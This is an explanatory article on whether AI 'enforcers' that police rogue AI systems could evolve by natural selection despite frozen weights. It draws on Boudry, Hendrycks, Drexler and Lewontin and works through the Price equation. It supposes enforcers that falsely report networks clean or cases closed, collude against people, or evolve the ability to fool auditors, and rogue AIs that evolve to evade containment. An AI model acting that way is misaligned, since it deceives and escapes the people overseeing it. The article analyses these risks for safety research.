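# Can AI enforcers with frozen weights evolve by natural selection?

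## AI enforcers and the argument that they cannot evolve

An AI enforcer is an AI system whose job is to detect, stop or remove other AI systems that break rules or copy themselves without permission. The idea is part of a wider debate about what to do if AI systems escape human control. The case for enforcers is that software copies itself and acts faster than people can follow, so the system pursuing it should also be software. But natural selection tends to favour things that get kept and copied, and some writers expect it to shape AI systems much as it shaped animals. If so, it might shape the enforcers too. One objection is that an enforcer cannot evolve at all, because it is a fixed file of numbers that only its developer copies.

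The philosopher Maarten Boudry states the proposal most bluntly in *What Does AI Want?* (2026): "We'll need docile and fully domesticated AIs to hunt down the feral ones." In these terms, borrowed from animal breeding, people decide when a domesticated AI is copied, while a feral AI copies itself without human control. His earlier essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026) compares this to the contest between hackers and antivirus companies. A hacker who writes a new computer virus gains an advantage until the antivirus companies catch up, and this has gone on for decades without a catastrophe. Boudry expects something similar with self-copying AI, which he thinks will probably get loose eventually, by accident or malice.

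In that essay he also accepts an awkward point from three scientists, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, whose 2026 paper on "evolvable AI" in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* set off the exchange. If a containment measure misses some of its targets, the ones left are those best at evading it, just as antibiotics leave behind resistant bacteria. The hunted AIs therefore evolve, partly because they are hunted. The plan depends on the hunters not evolving, or evolving only in directions that people choose.

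Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, proposes a more political version, which he calls an AI "Leviathan" after Thomas Hobbes's name for a collective with a monopoly on legitimate violence. A group of cooperating AIs, with help from humans, stops any one AI from exploiting the others or seizing control. Hendrycks takes the pattern from the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who described how human groups jointly restrain would-be tyrants, and he thinks it may be the best defence against individual selfish AIs. Its members have differing goals and delegate some of their power in exchange for protection, which makes them much more like citizens than Boudry's hunters, which are tools under human control. Hendrycks therefore worries about them more. The arrangement would fail if one agent were stronger than all the rest combined, and it would be catastrophic if the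 members colluded against people. To prevent collusion, he suggests making the AIs depend on humans in some way, but adds that they may eventually evolve a way around this dependence.

AI enforcement exists only in parts. AI laboratories run some models as monitors that read what other models write and do, and flag what looks wrong. Investigators also use AI after an incident, when it is too late to stop it. When METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the 2026 Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents carried out a hack, it had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million file fragments to examine. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the team gave much of the reading to AI, spent roughly $400,000 on it, and ended with doubts about whether the AI readers had reported accurately. In September 2026, two hotlines opened through which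 AI agents can report suspected misbehaviour by other agents (Euronews, *Got a rogue AI?*, 2026).

A standing AI police force with the power to pursue systems wherever they run is still only a proposal. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (2026) reports that security agents and gatekeepers now handle prevention while people usually clean up afterwards, though its author expects that to change as machines outpace people. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers a population of agents that copies itself across many organisations' systems, and finds that no party has the authority to enforce a shutdown everywhere, so even an effective enforcer would still need someone with the authority to deploy it.

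### How developers train, freeze and copy a model

The sceptic's argument depends on how a model gets from training to use.

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that uses them to turn input text into output text. In a method called gradient descent, a training program gives the model an example, measures the error in the output, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Later rounds of training reward the behaviour that the developer wants. When the developer stops training, the weights are frozen, which means that using the model no longer changes them.

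The developer stores the frozen weights and their settings as a master copy. To run the model, a server loads the weights from the master copy, and each running copy is called an instance. Thousands of instances can run at the same time, and switching one off does not change the master copy.

Suppose a company sells an enforcer that searches rented servers for unauthorised copies of AI models, and 10,000 instances of it are running. They all have the same weights, but what each one does also depends on the text it receives. Most of that text comes through the scaffold, the software around the model, which consists of its instructions, tools, rules and the code that links them. This enforcer's scaffold might include a description of what counts as an unauthorised copy, a tool for listing the programs on a server, and a rule that a human must approve every deletion. If an engineer removes that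 rule, the enforcer behaves very differently even though its weights haven't changed.

Memory works in a similar way. For example, an instance may store a note that rogue models on a certain network pose as video-processing jobs, and a later instance may read it before starting. The later instance then searches differently, though its weights are the same. Without stored notes, whatever an instance worked out is lost when its shift ends.

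The weights change when the developer retrains the model, perhaps using records of what deployed instances did, and releases the result as a new version with its own master copy. In AI Prospects' *The Resource Frame* (2026), Eric Drexler describes a variant he calls fleet learning, in which many instances share updates based on their pooled experience. The weights are therefore the only frozen part of an enforcer, and they stay frozen only as long as one version lasts.

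### Why Hendrycks expects selfish AIs

Hendrycks argues that AI development meets the conditions for natural selection, since AI systems vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some spread more than others. He also argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, so the most influential AIs will likely be selfish. By selfish behaviour he means behaviour that spreads an AI's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the AI intends to. Competition between companies and between states drives this selection. If one firm tells its agent never to break the law and another tells its agent not to get caught breaking it, the second agent has more options and generally does better, and firms with weaker designs copy the stronger ones. This can happen without anyone wanting a lawless agent. Enforcers are also products that customers compare, buy and replace, and Hendrycks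 notes that merely appearing useful can be enough to get a product adopted. If an enforcer that only reports a clean network is cheaper than one that keeps the network clean, and buyers cannot tell them apart, competition could spread the cheaper one.

### The sceptic's argument

The sceptic answers that enforcers with frozen weights fall outside this story altogether:

1. Natural selection needs heritable variation and differential reproduction. Individuals must differ, pass on their differences, and leave more or fewer descendants because of them.
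2. Copies of a frozen model do not vary.
3. Copies of a frozen model have no offspring, because the developer makes every copy.
4. So natural selection cannot act on them.

Given premise 1, either premise 2 or premise 3 would be enough to reach the conclusion, so a critic has to answer both. The intuition behind the argument is strong. Suppose one of the 10,000 instances lets a rogue model escape in return for computing time, while another catches forty rogue models in a night. The next evening the developer starts 10,000 fresh instances from the same file, and neither of the earlier instances has contributed anything to them.

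Several writers hold parts of this argument, but hardly anyone holds all of it. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun come closest to its conclusion in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). They argue that humans link intelligence with dominance because both helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. AI systems, they say, never went through natural selection, so they didn't need a survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. This argument is about AI's origins and doesn't depend on frozen weights. It also doesn't rule out selection starting later, once many AI systems are in use and some last longer than others.

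Premise 3 draws mostly on Drexler. In biology, he writes, selection works on whole organisms. Each one descends from an unbroken chain of physical copying, and an organism that fails to maintain itself is eliminated, so self-preservation underlies everything else an animal does. In machine learning, selection works on parameters (another word for weights), architectures and training procedures, "not whole systems facing survival pressures". It favors configurations that do well at tasks people care about. An AI doesn't need to reproduce, since somebody else can build and copy it, or to persist, since an operator can start it on demand and discard it afterwards. A single "system" may even be dozens of models that run briefly for one job, with no lasting entity whose survival could be at stake.

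Yet Drexler would not accept premise 4. He thinks the selection pressures on AI are real and consequential, and that they favor pleasing humans, much as the breeding of domestic animals did. That also worries him, because systems that are very good at giving people what they seem to want can do great harm. He also limits his thesis to what emerges by default. Models train on a great deal of writing by and about people who want power and survival, and they can reproduce those patterns when the context prompts them to. An enforcer could pick up bad habits that way without any selection among enforcers.

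Drawing on Drexler, Boudry argues that a gene has something like an interest in deceiving, because its future numbers depend on whether the deception works, whereas a deployed language model has no such interest, because its future propagation doesn't depend on whom it deceives. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he argues that deceptive behaviour in AI seems to reduce fitness, because laboratories respond by retraining the model and selecting against the behaviour in later releases. These claims are consistent only if the first is about a single instance of a model and the second is about a line of versions. Boudry is right about instances, since the corrupt enforcer described above gains no descendants. But a laboratory can select only against deception it notices, so in a line of versions, whether a deception succeeds does affect what is carried forward.

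Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the fullest philosophical reply to Hendrycks, part company with the sceptic early on. They accept that AI development meets the minimal conditions for natural selection, which go back to the biologist Richard Lewontin. Those conditions do not specify where variation comes from or who decides which variants multiply. Engineers may design every change and pick every winner, and the conditions still hold. A developer who makes all the copies is therefore no obstacle, and the move from premise 3 to premise 4 fails for AI in general. (They do mention a case that resembles premise 2. Most computer viruses spread at different rates but have no source of mutation, and Boudry and Friederich class them as a marginal kind of Darwinian evolution.)

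Boudry and Friederich dispute what Hendrycks infers from the minimal definition of natural selection. His conclusions, they argue, follow only from blind selection, in which no intelligent agent chooses what gets copied. As long as people control which systems get copied, selfish systems have no clear advantage and may well be the first to be eliminated. Hendrycks had anticipated some of this in an appendix. He sees little use in separating artificial from natural selection, because the people choosing are themselves under competitive pressure and often pick what keeps them in business. Boudry and Friederich reply that the label is a verbal matter, but that the presence of a chooser with foresight is crucial to predicting which traits will be selected.

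Hendrycks also rejects the idea behind premise 3. He argues that selection needs only some resemblance between one round and the next, not parents and offspring. Even a model that a company trains from scratch meets this condition if the company reuses the design, data or training environment of an earlier success.

The sceptic's conclusion is therefore most secure when comparing instances of one version while that version is in service. Premises 2 and 3 cover only instances, not the notes that instances leave for one another, the scaffolds that engineers copy and edit, or the versions that retraining produces. An enforcer that never changed in any of these respects would also work poorly. Boudry expects an arms race in which offence and defence keep adapting, and antivirus software is useful only because companies keep updating it. Somebody has to revise the enforcers as the feral AIs change,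 and each revision is a chance to keep some traits and drop others.

The argument tends to treat two separate questions as one. The first is whether any selection occurs among enforcers, in the minimal sense that variants differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some last or spread more than others, whoever does the choosing. The second is whether that selection favours self-serving traits, which help an enforcer get kept and copied at the expense of the job people gave it. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry lean towards yes on both. According to a 2026 statement from the Hungarian research network HUN-REN, they think that AI systems may soon meet all the criteria for genuine Darwinian evolution, and Müller warns that such systems would be particularly hard to control. Boudry separates the two questions in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026). He writes that selection does not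 by itself make AIs selfish or dangerous, and that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. The sceptic hopes to settle the second question by answering no to the first. If the answer to the first is yes, the second is still open, and selection might just as well be making enforcers better at their work.

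## Natural selection defined: variation, heredity and differences in fitness

The sceptic's first premise, that natural selection needs heritable variation and differential reproduction, is close to the definition most biologists learn. It goes back to a short passage in which Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals differ, different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents who contribute more to later generations tend to have offspring who do so too. He later reworded them. Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher of biology, quotes the 1985 wording in his textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*. In paraphrase:

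1. **Variation.** Members of a species differ in their bodies, physiology or behaviour.
2. **Heredity.** Offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals.
3. **Differential fitness.** Different variants leave different numbers of offspring, in the next generation or a later one.

One of Darwin's examples, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*, shows all three conditions. Some wolves have longer legs than others (variation). The long-legged wolves run faster, catch more prey and starve less often, so they raise more cubs (difference in fitness). Their cubs tend to have long legs too (heredity). The next generation therefore has longer legs on average. If every wolf had the same legs, leg length could not give any of them an advantage. If leg length made no difference to hunting, long-legged wolves would not raise more cubs. And if some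 wolves had long legs only because they ate well as cubs, their own cubs would not inherit them, and the average would not rise from one generation to the next.

Lewontin did not specify a mechanism of inheritance, so traits could pass through culture as well as genes. He also did not require a struggle for resources. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use and one divides faster, the faster strain's share of the population still rises.

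The bacteria example also shows a small error in the 1985 wording, because a cell of either strain leaves exactly two daughters and the strains differ only in how fast they divide. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2007) therefore refers to different *rates* of reproduction in his own summary. He adds that variation need not be random, and that the distinction between natural and artificial selection has no theoretical importance within biology.

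The conditions also don't require anything alive. Lewontin describes test-tube experiments by Sol Spiegelman and colleagues, who mixed the building blocks of RNA with an enzyme that copies it, then added a single RNA molecule as a template. Copying errors produced mutants, and some of them spread. In the presence of a chemical that slowed copying, one mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes, while the original took 4.1. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute, so the mutant's advantage depended on the chemical. The RNA evolved even though the experimenters supplied the enzyme that copied it.

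Lewontin did, however, rule out natural selection among the first complex molecules because, he wrote, they had no reproduction and no heredity. On the view of life's origin current in 1970, these molecules did not serve as templates for making more of themselves. The sceptic's argument about enforcers is nearly the same.

### Selection, evolution and drift

Biologists use "selection" in two senses, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls focused and capacious. In the focused sense, selection is only the step at which a trait affects how much its bearers contribute to the next round. In the capacious sense, it is the whole cycle, including inheritance. Lewontin's conditions apply to selection in this capacious sense. Evolution is change in the make-up of a population, whatever the cause.

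Selection in the focused sense can happen without evolution. Godfrey-Smith's textbook example has two large and two small individuals. The large ones have more offspring, but some of those offspring are small, and the next generation again has two of each. Darwin used selection to explain why certain plants keep two forms of flower. He thought that having both forms helped the plants cross with one another, so selection preserved the mixture.

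Evolution can also happen without selection. If a rockfall kills several short-legged wolves in their den, the average leg length goes up, even though their short legs did not cause their deaths. Biologists call this kind of accidental change drift. Lewontin's wording does not exclude it, because the short-legged wolves did leave fewer offspring.

One remedy is to define fitness as a tendency rather than a result. An organism with an even chance of having no offspring or ten has five expected offspring, although it will never have exactly five. The philosopher Samir Okasha proposed treating the part of reproductive success that matches expectation as selection and the deviation from it as drift. Godfrey-Smith objects that a result can match the expected value by luck. A fair coin may land heads five times in ten because a chance gust of wind affected each toss. He prefers a causal test, under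 which natural selection acts on a trait only if differences in that trait partly cause the differences in reproduction.

The same test applies to traits that spread only because they occur alongside useful ones. If tall plants also happen to have blue leaves, and height helps them while leaf colour does nothing, blue leaves will become more common without being selected for. In his textbook, Godfrey-Smith is less sure that the boundary between selection and accident is deep, since accidents have ordinary physical causes too. But for enforcers it is useful to know whether a trait spread because of what it does, since we have reason to expect it to keep spreading only in that case.

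### The Price equation and three enforcer versions

George Price gave up an engineering job at IBM at 44 to work on evolutionary genetics. Between 1970 and 1972 he published an equation that separates the effect of selection from everything else that changes a population's average:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

The symbols are as follows.

- z is the trait, measured as a number, and z̄ is its average in the present population. Δz̄ is the change in that average by the next round.
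- w is fitness: how many members of the next round trace back to one present member. Its average is w̄.
- Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and trait, that is, the average of w times z, minus w̄ times z̄. It is positive when members with more of the trait also have higher fitness.
- Δz, without the bar, is the difference between a member's own trait and the average trait of its successors.
- E means the average over the present population, so E(wΔz) gives more weight to members with more successors.

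Frank (1995) derives the equation in a few lines in *George Price's Contributions to Evolutionary Genetics*. Let q be a type's share of the population. The share of the next round that traces back to this type is qw/w̄, and the trait there is z + Δz. The new average is therefore the sum of (qw/w̄)(z + Δz) over all types. Subtracting the old average, the sum of qz, leaves two sums. The first, the sum of q(w/w̄ − 1)z, equals the covariance divided by w̄. The second, the sum of q(w/w̄)Δz, is the equation's second term.

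Suppose a client rents enforcers to search its servers for unauthorised AI copies. In many cases it is unclear whether a program is a rogue model or a customer's legitimate job. The client runs three versions of the enforcer, which differ in how often they shut down the program in these unclear cases.

| Version | Acts on doubtful cases (z) | Instances this year | Instances next year | Fitness (w) |
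|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 100 | 50 | 0.5 |
| B | 30% | 100 | 100 | 1.0 |
| C | 40% | 100 | 150 | 1.5 |

This year the average is 30%. Next year it is (50 × 20 + 100 × 30 + 150 × 40)/300, or 33.3%. The covariance term gives the same increase of 3.3 percentage points. The average of w times z is (0.5 × 20 + 1 × 30 + 1.5 × 40)/3 = 33.3, and subtracting average fitness times average z, 1 × 30, leaves 3.3. The second term is zero because the weights are frozen and nobody has altered the scaffolds, so each version acts next year as it did this year.

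If the developer also adds an instruction that makes every version 3.3 points more cautious, the second term becomes −3.3 and the average stays at 30%. The client's choice still has the same effect, but the population has not evolved.

Suppose instead that all 300 instances are copies of version B with the same scaffold, each acting on 30% of doubtful cases. If the client deletes 200 of them, or triples half and deletes the rest, the average remains 30%. The covariance is zero because the trait does not vary. This is the mathematical form of the sceptic's second premise. *If* copies of a frozen model do not differ in a trait, no pattern of keeping and deleting them can select for that trait. For the same reason, it does not matter which 50 instances of version A the client switches off, since instances of one version are interchangeable here and selection is among versions.

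The equation does not show why the numbers changed. The client may have wanted a stricter enforcer. A fire may have destroyed half of the servers that ran version A, and the client may have refilled the space with whichever version was easiest to install. Or version C may have been the cheapest. The covariance term is 3.3 points in all three cases, but the client selected for strictness only in the first. The second is a case of drift. In the third, strictness spread because it came with a low price, and a self-serving habit could spread in the same way.

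Frank calls the equation a mathematical tautology, though not as a criticism. It holds for any population whose members can be matched to successors, because it only rearranges the definition of an average. It doesn't predict the future by itself, because it gives next year's average but not next year's covariance, which depends on facts that must be supplied separately. The biologist Andy Gardner suggests that its main value is as a general theory of selection, not as a forecasting tool.

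### Selection among things that never reproduce

Price set out his idea of a general theory of selection in "The Nature of Selection", published in 1995, twenty years after his death. Frank reprints its opening, in which Price argues that genetics is only one place where selection happens. His other examples include trial-and-error learning, which selects among behaviours, and recrystallisation, in which impure and irregular crystals dissolve while well-formed ones grow. He also lists the great over-representation of jawbones among the remains of early humans, the rise and fall of firms, and the sorting of rival hypotheses by experiment. Price compared the state of the subject with communication theory before Claude Shannon, who could build a mathematical theory only because an engineer, Ralph Hartley, had first defined information without reference to meaning. Price thought selection needed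 a similarly physical definition that left out preferences and decisions.

His definition compares two sets, one before and one after. Each member of the first set has a counterpart, possibly empty, in the second. The counterpart may consist of the same material, derive from the original, contain replicas of it, or have "some other special close relation" to it. Selection on a property is any process that produces the second set so that the amounts of the counterparts are non-randomly related to the original members' values of that property. Hodgson and Knudsen (2006), two economists who apply the definition to firms, quote it in full in *The Nature and Units of Social Selection*.

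Bones in the ground can undergo selection in Price's sense even though they have no offspring. A jawbone that survives is its own counterpart, while a rib that rots away has none. The client's decision to keep some enforcers and delete others is also selection in this sense. The molecules that Lewontin ruled out would undergo it too if some kinds fell apart sooner than others.

This is partly a disagreement about a word, but things that only persist change very differently over time from things that reproduce, and Hodgson and Knudsen build their paper around that difference. They use Price's term *subset selection* for a round in which some members disappear and the rest carry on. If a wolverine catches the slowest reindeer, the herd's average speed rises before any calf is born. Subset selection doesn't guarantee improvement, since an avalanche that kills reindeer at random also changes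 the herd, and a predator that preferred fast reindeer would make it slower. In what they call *generative selection*, survivors replicate imperfectly, and each round of copying introduces new variants.

Subset selection is quick. A wave of bankruptcies, for example, can change an industry within days. But each round reduces variation until only one kind is left, or none, and the process stops. Generative selection can go on indefinitely.

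### A single choice and cumulative selection

The client with three versions does not fit neatly into either kind. It deletes instances of version A and orders new ones of version C, so copying takes place. Because the copies are exact, however, they restore the number of instances but not the variety.

Suppose the client repeats its choice every year with the same relative preferences. The average, which started at 30% and rose to 33.3%, reaches 35.7% in the second year and 37.2% in the third. The steps shrink from 3.3 points to 2.4 and then 1.5 because more of the instances are already version C, which leaves less variation for selection to act on. The average approaches 40% but never passes it, since no version acts on more than 40% of doubtful cases. The client could have reached 40% immediately by buying only version C.

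Selection can go further if the developer produces new variants. Suppose the developer retires A and B and builds three successors from version C, which act on 35%, 40% and 45% of doubtful cases. A client with the same preference now pushes the average towards 45%. If the next versions are built from the 45% one, some may act on 50%, and after several rounds the enforcer may be one that no engineer would have thought of building at the start. This is cumulative selection, in which each round starts from the result of the last and adds new variation.

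Over many rounds, natural selection helps to explain how variants came to exist as well as how common they are, because it changes the stock on which new variation arises. In a single round, it explains only how common they are. *Evolution and Natural Selection* draws this distinction in reply to an old argument that selection never creates anything. The botanist Hugo de Vries, for example, called it "only a sieve", which removes the unfit after something else has produced the variants. Suppose that an eye needs one last mutation, which works only in animals that already have everything else in place. The mutation has many chances to occur in the right place if selection has made such animals numerous, and hardly any if they are rare.

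Godfrey-Smith notes that people had the idea of variation and culling long before Darwin. The ancient writers Empedocles and Lucretius imagined that all sorts of creatures arose at the beginning of the world and that the monsters then died off. This single round of variation and elimination could remove the monsters but could not build a complex organ such as an eye.

Fears about enforcers are mostly about cumulative selection. Nobody expects a developer to release a version with a complex ability to fool auditors, so if that ability appears, it will probably have developed in small steps. But a single round of selection can also do harm. One of the three versions may already have a fault that the client can't see, such as reporting open cases as closed. If the client prefers that version for some reason, one round of buying can put it on every server, even with no new variation.

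### Does selection need reproduction?

Lewontin's 1970 account of natural selection refers to rates of "survival and reproduction", while his 1985 account refers only to numbers of offspring. Godfrey-Smith considers whether differences in survival are enough without reproduction, using a case he calls culling. One of two types in a population dies of disease more often than the other, and nobody reproduces during the period in question. He leans towards denying that this is evolution by natural selection, and calls it part of such a process. He also thinks it pointless to argue over the exact boundary. In his view, clear cases include reproduction and run over many generations, and the further a case is from those, the less it deserves to be called evolution by natural selection.

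Other philosophers have deliberately changed the definition of natural selection. *Evolution by means of natural selection without reproduction* (Papale, 2020) reviews several of these revisions and offers another. Frédéric Bouchard's main example is the quaking aspen, a tree that sends up new trunks from a shared root system. One aspen can look like a forest, cover more than 100 acres and live for thousands of years. Bouchard argues that the aspen succeeds by lasting and growing, so lasting should count towards fitness.

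Pierrick Bourrat considers populations of "survivors", which never reproduce but differ in how long they last. He holds that natural selection acts on them, though weakly, since they usually die out before they can accumulate improvements. He thinks that with a large enough population and enough mutation, even survivors could occasionally evolve something new, and that reproduction may have begun that way.

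Doolittle and Inkpen consider communities of microbes that perform a chemical process together. The species come and go, and no community is the parent of another, yet the process recurs because new species that can live by carrying out its steps keep arriving. Doolittle and Inkpen conclude that selection can act on the process itself.

Papale accepts that reproduction is optional but thinks that persistence alone explains too little, since a population that only loses members can usually do no more than change its make-up on the way to extinction. He adds that the aspen is a poor example of evolution without reproduction, because its trunks and cells produce new trunks and cells. To explain why some variants become more common, he requires only that a population has variation that leads to differences in fitness and that its present make-up depends on its earlier make-up. For selection to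 build new adaptations, the population must also be able to maintain or increase its size, by any process that produces new members.

That process does not require parents. Papale borrows a thought experiment from Mathieu Charbonneau, in which a machine synthesises bacteria, exposes them to a harsh environment, records which ones do well, and uses the record to synthesise the next batch. No bacterium ever divides, yet the batches can improve for as long as the machine runs. A developer who builds each enforcer version from the record of the previous one does much the same thing, though whether the earlier version counts as a parent is a separate question.

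The broader definition is more useful here because it counts persistence. Under it, a client's decision to keep version C and drop version A is selection, and one can go on to ask what it favours. The narrow definition excludes whatever clients and developers do to software merely because software has no offspring, even if the result is the same as natural selection would produce.

The drawback of the broad definition is that it covers so much. If jawbones and crystals undergo selection, we learn very little from finding that enforcers do too, and certainly not that they will become cunning. Anyone who uses the broad definition to establish that selection occurs, then predicts its results from what is known about animals, has switched definitions, because the abilities that make animals worrying models for AI came from cumulative selection over very many generations.

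Papale's worry about extinction applies only partly to software. Unlike wolves and molecules, a stored file of weights does not wear out, and a developer can start as many instances from it as a client will pay for. A population of enforcers that receives no new variants therefore need not shrink, but it gets stuck, like the client's servers at 40%. Papale's extra condition is also not sufficient, because exact copies can keep up the numbers without adding anything new, and his own account relies on mutation for novelty.

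The sceptic's first premise is therefore too strict for selection in general, because differences in survival are enough to change a population, as when a wolverine preys on reindeer. It is roughly right for cumulative selection, if "reproduction" can mean any process that makes new members, carries over the traits of the successful ones and introduces some differences. The absence of offspring therefore does not by itself rule out selection. This correction does not weaken the claim that copies of a frozen model do not vary. On Lewontin's, Price's and Papale's definitions, selection cannot act on a population without differences.

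## Variation: whether copies of one frozen model differ

The sceptic's second premise, that copies of a frozen model do not vary, is almost exactly true of the weights. When a server starts an enforcer, it copies a file, which ordinary software can check. The developer uses a function to compute a short string of characters, called a checksum, from the master copy, and the server applies the same function to its own copy. If even one bit has changed, the two checksums will almost certainly differ, and the server can discard its copy and fetch another.

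Cells check their copies too, but less strictly. Boudry and Friederich cite an error rate of about 1 letter in 100,000 for the initial copying of DNA, which proofreading and repair reduce to at most about 1 in 10 billion per generation in organisms such as animals and plants. They give no matching figure for digital copying, which depends on the equipment and on disturbances such as cosmic rays. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights takes up 16 trillion bits. If a server copied this file only as accurately as a cell copies its DNA, counting each bit as a letter, up to about 1,600 bits would be wrong. With the checksum, the expected number is close to zero.

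A cosmic ray can still flip a bit in a server's memory after the server loads the file, but the error affects one instance and lasts only until someone restarts it. The next instance loads the master copy, which doesn't have the error, so errors don't build up. A cell, by contrast, copies the DNA it inherited, including any errors.

Boudry and Friederich point out that natural selection needs copying that is accurate but not perfect. Weights are copied too accurately to supply mutations. Like most computer viruses, a frozen model multiplies without varying, though Boudry has since added that hackers build some viruses to mutate their own code. Exact copying therefore doesn't prevent variation that somebody adds on purpose. Boudry and Friederich ask whether variation in AI will come mainly from copying errors or from designers, and on these numbers copying errors can contribute hardly anything.

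### Random sampling and rounding

Two instances with identical weights often behave differently even when they receive the same text, mainly because their output is deliberately randomized. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the less likely tokens come up.

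Version B of the client's enforcer shuts down 30% of doubtful programs. If every instance has the same 30% chance of shutting down any such program, and 10,000 instances each handle ten doubtful cases in a week, about 280 will shut down none and about 470 will shut down six or more. These groups would look like lenient and strict enforcers, but if a client who wanted strictness kept only the 470, they would average about 30% the following week.

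Repeating a question usually produces some different answers, even when engineers set the temperature to zero so that the software always picks the most likely token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes a test that sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to one of Alibaba's Qwen models 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

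The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. If a computer keeps three digits, 1,230 + 4 + 4 comes to 1,230 when it adds from the left, because it rounds away each 4. It comes to 1,240 when it adds the two 4s first. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. One user's answer therefore depends slightly on how busy the server is. When two tokens are nearly tied, the rounding difference is enough to change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text continues from that token.

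When Thinking Machines Lab used software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The model ran more slowly, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to process a set of requests in a separate test. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34%. A developer can therefore remove this kind of difference by accepting slower processing.

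*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) summarises experiments by Yuan and colleagues, who varied the type of chip, the number of chips and the batch size. Accuracy on a mathematics competition differed by up to 9% across 12 set-ups, even though the software always picked the most likely token. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that rounding has a negligible effect on tokens whose probability is close to 0 or 1 and a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. Rounding would therefore seldom change an enforcer's decisions in clear cases, but it might often change them in doubtful ones.

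Differences caused by random sampling or server load do not carry over to later instances. Differences caused by the type of chip can last, because an operator who always runs enforcers on the same chips keeps any small tendency those chips produce. This is a borderline case, since the tendency comes from the operator's equipment rather than the model.

### Identical enforcers in easy and hard districts

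Suppose a developer starts 10,000 instances of one version, with the same scaffold and no stored notes, and assigns them to different parts of the internet. Half go to easy districts, where rogue models run openly and each instance finds 20 a month. Half go to hard districts, where rogue models disguise themselves and each instance finds 5. After a month the client shuts down the 5,000 instances that found the fewest rogue models, all in the hard districts, and starts 5,000 new ones in their places.

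If we count each new instance as a survivor's successor, every survivor has a fitness of 2 and every instance in a hard district has a fitness of 0. Yet the results are the same the next month, 20 in the easy districts and 5 in the hard ones.

The Price equation shows why the shutdowns did not change the average number of rogue models found. Let the trait be the number an instance finds in a month, which averages 12.5. The covariance term is (2 × 20 + 0 × 5)/2 − 12.5, or +7.5, because the client favoured instances with high numbers. But each survivor now has two successors, itself in an easy district and another instance in a hard one. They average 12.5, which is 7.5 below the survivor's own 20, so the second term is −7.5 and the total change is zero. If the trait is instead the chance of spotting a rogue model under given conditions, all 10,000 instances have the same value, so the covariance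 is zero.

The Danish botanist Wilhelm Johannsen studied pure lines of beans, each descended from a single self-pollinating plant. Beans within a line still differ in weight, partly because some pods sit where the plant feeds them better. According to LON-CAPA's *The Behaviour of Genes in Populations*, Johannsen bred from the lightest and heaviest beans of a line over several generations, and the average weight did not change. Similarly, one copy of a frozen model can have a better enforcement record than another because it works in an easier district.

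Selection did work on a mixture of lines. LON-CAPA gives figures for a variety of brown beans that appears to contain many lines, because heavier mother beans had heavier offspring. The offspring of the heaviest class averaged 56.0 on the scale used, and those of the lightest averaged 43.8. According to Peirson, in *Wilhelm Johannsen's Genotype-Phenotype Distinction*, Johannsen showed that the group a plant belonged to predicted its seeds better than its mother's characteristics did. In 1909 he introduced the words *genotype* for the hereditary make-up and *phenotype* for the traits a particular organism shows. He concluded that selection could only sort genotypes that already existed.

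The client in the example could still do lasting damage without changing its enforcers. If it decided hard districts were a waste of money and didn't replace the instances there, the average would rise to 20, but nobody would be looking for the disguised models.

### What a new instance can start with

An enforcer's record in a district is like a phenotype. Its genotype, for this purpose, is everything a new instance starts with, which includes much more than the weights.

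| What differs | Does a new instance start with it? |
|---|---|
| A bit flipped in one server's memory | No |
| Random sampling and server load | No |
| The district where an instance works | Only if the client posts it there |
| Text that an instance has read during its current job | Only if someone or something stores it as notes |
| Stored notes | Yes, if the new instance reads them |
| Instructions, tools and rules | Yes |
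| Type of chip, compression of the weights | Yes, if the operator keeps the setting |
| Extra training, and small add-on sets of weights | Yes |
| Version and supplier | Yes |

*Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026), a letter responding to Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, similarly lists prompts, memories, adapters, tools, code and policies as things that can persist from one agent to the next. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains separately and loads alongside the frozen ones. The listed items can change when someone rewrites, fine-tunes (trains further) or merges them, or when an agent modifies itself. Rana and Singh therefore want regulators to ask about the system around a model, "Can this system become a lineage?"

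Only enforcers with the same weights are copies of one frozen model, but the rest of the list still matters because a client keeps or drops whole enforcers, including their instructions and tools. Two enforcers with the same weights but different instructions are different agents. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), which applies evolutionary theory to AI agents, equates Darwinian evolution in AI with selection among existing variants of models *or agents*.

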